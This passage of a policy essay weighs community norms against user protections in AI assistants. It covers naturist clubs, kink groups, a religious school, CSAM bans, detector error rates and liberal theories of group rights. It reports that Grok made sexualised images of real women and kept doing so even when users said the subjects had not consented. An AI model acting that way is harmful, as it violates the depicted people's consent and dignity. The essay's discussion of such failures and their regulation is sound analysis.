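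| Who verifies adulthood | Nobody, as the guide is not sexual | Nobody; the service assumes some users are minors | The deployer, keeping as little data as possible | Nobody; the school knows its pupils are minors |
| Who answers for mistakes | Club for wrong rules, developer for wrongful refusals | Charity, and the developer for known model faults | Deployer first, and the developer for known model faults | School, and the developer if its protections fail |

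Dividing authority this way makes it harder for a user to find out who made a particular decision. The Oversight Board recommended that developers give users a clear and specific notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped or blocked an answer. The same notice could also name the deployer's instruction or the community's rule. A model's own account of a refusal is unreliable, so the notice would have to come, where possible, from the software that applied the rule. If the secretary learned that the campsite firm had removed the advice on erections, she could ask the firm to change its setting or use another assistant. If the club's own rule had removed it, she could raise the rule at the next committee meeting.

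## Children, consent and dissenting members

A naturist club can set its own rules on towels, but developers should not let an assistant draw a nude child even if the club's members vote for it. A community's authority comes from what its adult members agree to do together, so it doesn't extend to people who are too young to agree or who never joined. Leaders who use that authority against their own members give developers less reason to defer to them.

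### Children at a naturist beach

Developers ban all sexual content involving minors, whether the children are real or invented. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) applies the ban to AI-generated images, fiction and roleplay. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the early-2025 Model Spec, this was the only material in the "prohibited content" category, which did not include erotica. Runway, which makes video generators, threatens permanent bans for such content in *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

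The rule still applies to a community that becomes a deployer. If a deployer's users try to make or upload child sexual abuse material, OpenAI gives the deployer a chance to remove those users, and bans the deployer if it lets the problem continue. OpenAI also reports the users to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

None of this conflicts with naturist norms, since naturists don't regard their children's nudity as sexual either. But many clubs welcome families, so children swim nude beside their parents, and some parents photograph their own children. American law doesn't treat nudity alone as child sexual abuse material. Courts often use factors from *United States v. Dost* (1986), including the pose, the setting and whether the picture seems designed to arouse. Judges disagree about how to apply these factors,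 and a classifier has less information than a judge.

Some abuse detectors are trained on real abuse images, while others use proxies, such as signs of nudity combined with an estimate of age. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, proxy systems can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. They would presumably also flag a photo of a family at a naturist beach, because it shows both nudity and a child.

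Wrongly flagging an innocent photo of a child can do serious damage. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found no crime, but Google would not restore the account. A naturist parent who asked an assistant to brighten a holiday snapshot could face the same problem.

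Better detectors would reduce this risk. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier, free to vetted organisations, that estimates whether a picture shows child sexual abuse and whether AI made it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 pictures, 30 of them abusive, the new one would flag 52, about 30 of them abusive, and false alarms would fall from 70 to about 22. Reviewers at fal, a company that tested the classifier early, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. These figures don't show how the classifier rates a family's beach photographs.

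The classifier also protects some children better than others. It caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing the gap. Other companies don't publish comparable figures, so their tools may be no better.

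OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced that when someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT now shows a warning and points the person towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

### Why a generator should refuse every nude child

Platforms sometimes have good reason to keep a picture of a naked child. In 2016 Facebook removed Nick Ut's photograph of a nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after protests. That photograph records a real event, which a generated image would not. A naturist club that wants a page for families loses very little by showing adults swimming or children wrapped in towels instead.

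Allowing an assistant to draw nude children in naturist scenes carries a far greater risk than refusing. A developer cannot tell a naturist parent from somebody who wants sexual pictures of children and describes an innocent beach scene to get them. To draw the innocent scene, the model would need to be able to draw nude children in general, and people could misuse that ability. The developer would also struggle to check whether a rule that allowed only innocent scenes worked. OpenAI points out that US law forbids testing a model's safeguards with abuse images, even simulated ones.

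A complete ban has drawbacks, because it blocks a drawing for a paediatric textbook, a painting of cherubs, and a picture of everyday life among peoples whose children customarily wear little. Human illustrators and existing pictures can meet most of these needs. The ban also affects the lake club's picture of adults, since a developer has reason to reject any nude figure who could pass for seventeen. The refusal message should explain that the rule covers every nude child in every setting, so that it doesn't imply that a family or a people is indecent.

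Text is different, because it can discuss children at a naturist club without describing their bodies. An assistant should help the club's secretary write a safeguarding policy, a rule about who must accompany a child, and advice for parents whose teenager no longer wants to undress. That advice should be to let the teenager stay dressed. The assistant should also help a teacher write a lesson on puberty, a charity explain grooming in terms a ten-year-old can follow, and a survivor write about childhood abuse without graphic detail. An assistant that refuses such requests because they mention children and nudity together withholds information that helps to keep children safe.

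### Grok and people who never agreed

In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites figures from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than two every second. The count includes sexualised images whether or not anyone had consented, and some may show invented women or be based on users' own photographs.

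X first blamed its users, warning through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). As criticism grew, X stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing or sexual situations, for all users, including paying subscribers. X also said it had removed the altered images of children and banned the users who made them, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*.

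The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Developers usually find consent hard to verify, but in these cases the users had told Grok there was none. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes remained on the Grok platform.

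Grok was only part of the problem on X. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch reported a post that offered to show readers a neighbour without clothes, and X replied that the post broke no rule. X had refused his group's request for data in June 2025. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that Apple's and Google's app stores were more cooperative, and that early tests found few obvious "nudify" tools there. In May 2026, AANR complained that such tools were available in both stores, which suggests that less obvious ones get through.

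The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States have responded in different ways:

| | Rules for people who make or share the images | Rules for companies |
|---|---|---|
| UK | In England and Wales, a crime to share them and, since early 2026, to create them or ask for them | Online Safety Act duties to deal with illegal content |
| EU | Member states must make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes by June 2027 | Digital Services Act duties to assess and reduce risks |
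| US | The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish them | Since May 2026, platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |

Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026. The News International reports that by October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. X fixed this, so the rest of the case concerns illegal content and complaints. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

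*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced a formal investigation on January 26. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require X to assess and mitigate the risks its services create. The Commission can therefore fault X for launching a tool carelessly without having to prove that any particular image was illegal. It had already fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly for denying data to researchers.

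California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026. That month, the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes made without their consent. The Take It Down Act applies mainly after publication, when a victim has found the picture and must ask for its removal. A developer can act earlier, with a rule that stops the model from making the picture.

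A community's relaxed attitude to nudity does not give it permission to depict other people nude. The lake club's members can each agree to be seen nude by the others, but none of them can consent for a neighbour, so even a unanimous vote would not allow the club to depict her nude. The members may say that nudity is nothing to be ashamed of, but she has to live with the picture under her own community's norms. The French politician who circulated a photograph of a Muslim woman without her hijab made the same mistake.

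Membership in a community does not imply consent to a picture either, and naturists' own photography rules reflect this. When Meta's Oversight Board inferred consent in the Himba cases, it could consider how the women had faced the camera. A generated nude provides no such evidence, because the person never posed for it. A developer should therefore require the depicted person's consent to the specific use, and refuse the request if it cannot reliably verify that consent.

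### Protecting a group and restricting its members

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished between two claims a minority group can make, one for "external protections", which limit the larger society's power over the group, and one for "internal restrictions", which limit its own members' freedom to question or abandon its customs. He argued that liberals should support external protections where they make groups more equal, and should generally reject internal restrictions. He thought people need a secure culture to have meaningful choices, but also need to be able to reject parts of it.

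Kymlicka was writing mainly about national minorities and immigrants, not sexual subcultures, but his distinction is useful for reading the rules a deployer gives an assistant. Suppose the leaders of a kink group write instructions for an assistant that advises members on consent. An instruction not to treat consensual bondage as abuse is an external protection, because it keeps outsiders' norms from displacing the group's. An instruction to describe complaints about organisers as "miscommunication" and to discourage members from going to the police is an internal restriction, and the assistant should refuse to follow it.

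A rule such as "What happens here stays here" protects a teacher who could lose her job if parents learned about her private life, but it also protects an organiser who ignores a stop signal. FetLife's rules have prohibited members from publicly accusing one another of crimes. This guards against accusations that may be false or defamatory, but critics said the rule left newcomers without a warning about dangerous people. An assistant can respect the useful part of such a rule by keeping members' names private, while telling a member who has been hurt that she may talk to a doctor, a lawyer, a support service or the police.

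Kymlicka was cautious about forcing liberal principles on minorities that govern themselves, such as Native American tribes. His caution applies less here, because a group can still hold its own meetings and teach what it likes when a developer won't let its model mislead members. But it still applies somewhat when most groups depend on the same few developers. The minimum standard should forbid an assistant from hiding a member's options, without requiring the assistant to reform the group.

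### How far freedom to leave goes

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, would defer to communities much more. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he based their authority on freedom of association. If members accept a community's terms and are free to leave, outsiders should tolerate its rules, even those that liberals dislike. A state with the power to correct oppressive groups could also oppress harmless ones. Kink communities have good reason to take this risk seriously, because in *R v Brown* (1993) Britain's highest court upheld the convictions of men who had injured one another in consensual sadomasochism.

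Kymlicka replied that someone who cannot read, or knows nothing of the outside world, has little real freedom to leave. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin took the objection further in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that defenders of group rights overlook the home, where customs often give men control over women and girls. This criticism applied to Kymlicka too, because a group can guarantee formal civil liberties and still keep women subordinate within the family. In a later article on rights of exit, she argued that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. They may have less education and money of their own, and leaving can mean losing their family and everything familiar.

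A newcomer to a kink group who accuses a popular organiser may lose her friends, her partner and access to every event within driving distance. If she goes to the police, she may have to reveal practices she has hidden from her employer, and after *Brown* she may fear prosecution herself. Kukathas's argument seems to fit such groups well, because their members are adults and nobody stops them from leaving, but if she leaves, the organiser stays and meets the next newcomer. Given the risks of complaining, the absence of a public complaint is poor evidence that members accept how the group handles complaints.

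The gay pupil at a religious school has even less freedom. At fifteen he can't choose another school, and he can't leave home without great risk. Kukathas would leave most decisions about children to their parents and community. But his argument depends on people being able to leave eventually, and an assistant that told the pupil that every gay adult is miserable would make it harder for him to leave at eighteen. Even a developer that accepts Kukathas's general position has reason to forbid the assistant from saying this.

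Some of Okin's critics, including the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, objected that she judged minority cultures by Western standards and did not listen enough to the women in them. An assistant could easily repeat this mistake by treating a woman's question about how to arrange her hijab as a request for help leaving her religion, or by assuming that a kink submissive who asks about service rituals is a victim. The member's ability to find out her options, say no and get help is a better test of whether to intervene than how unequal the practice seems to outsiders.

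### Who may speak for a community

A community's leaders are the easiest members for a developer to consult, but they are a poor source on complaints about themselves. Okin wanted women, especially young women, to take full part in any negotiation over group rights, because older women sometimes gain standing by enforcing the rules. The equivalent in a kink group would be to ask newcomers and submissives as well as the organisers.

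Courts have faced the same problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court had considered mainly the interests of the parents and the state. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views, and he thought the others should be heard too.

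A small survey can easily miss dissenters. Suppose a group has 200 members, ten of whom have had a complaint brushed aside. A developer who interviews 20 members at random has about a 34% chance of meeting none of the ten. People who left in disgust are no longer on the membership list, so a survey of members will miss them whatever its size. Former members may hold grudges, but they can also speak without fear of losing their friends. The developer should invite them to comment, let current members answer anonymously, and avoid telling the leaders who said what.

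The evidence a developer needs before adopting a community's rule should depend on what the rule does. A committee can reasonably speak for the lake club on rules about towels, where mistakes matter little. If the same committee wanted the assistant to send every harassment complaint to the chairman, its approval would give the developer almost no reason to adopt the rule. No majority of members could justify the rule either, because they would be giving up somebody else's access to help.

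### What every member should be able to find out

Without minimum protections that deployers cannot override, an assistant would follow a deployer's instructions over a member's requests. That is sensible when a mathematics tutor is told not to reveal solutions, an example from OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec, but it would also let a school stop the assistant from telling a gay pupil where to get help.

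Developers already limit deployers' power in an emergency. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, and to give basic safety information when a life is at risk. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* asks deployers to refer children who report sexual images of themselves to services that can help remove the images, and to give children in immediate danger a way to reach emergency services.

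Members often need help before there is an emergency. Whatever the local rules say, an assistant should be willing to tell them:

- that they can withdraw consent at any time, and that no group rule replaces it;
- where to find help outside the community, without asking its leaders first;
- what the law and medical evidence say, even if the group teaches otherwise;
- whose rule the assistant is following when it declines to answer;
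- who may be able to read the conversation.

The assistant should give this information only when a member asks for it or seems to be in danger. A pupil who wants help with an essay on scripture doesn't need a helpline number at the end, and adding one every time would override the school's norms with unrequested commentary.

If the pupil asks whether being gay is an illness, the tutor should say no, and can add that the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990. It can then explain what the school teaches, as the school's belief, and mention that people of the same faith disagree about it. It should not press him to tell his family. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says models should encourage "offline relationships and trusted resources". This is good general advice, but his parents and teachers may be the people he is afraid of.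 The tutor should ask whom he trusts before suggesting anyone, and offer a confidential service for LGBTQ young people as an alternative.

The school deploys the tutor, so its staff may be able to read what the student writes. The tutor's first screen should carry a warning so that he knows this before he types the question.
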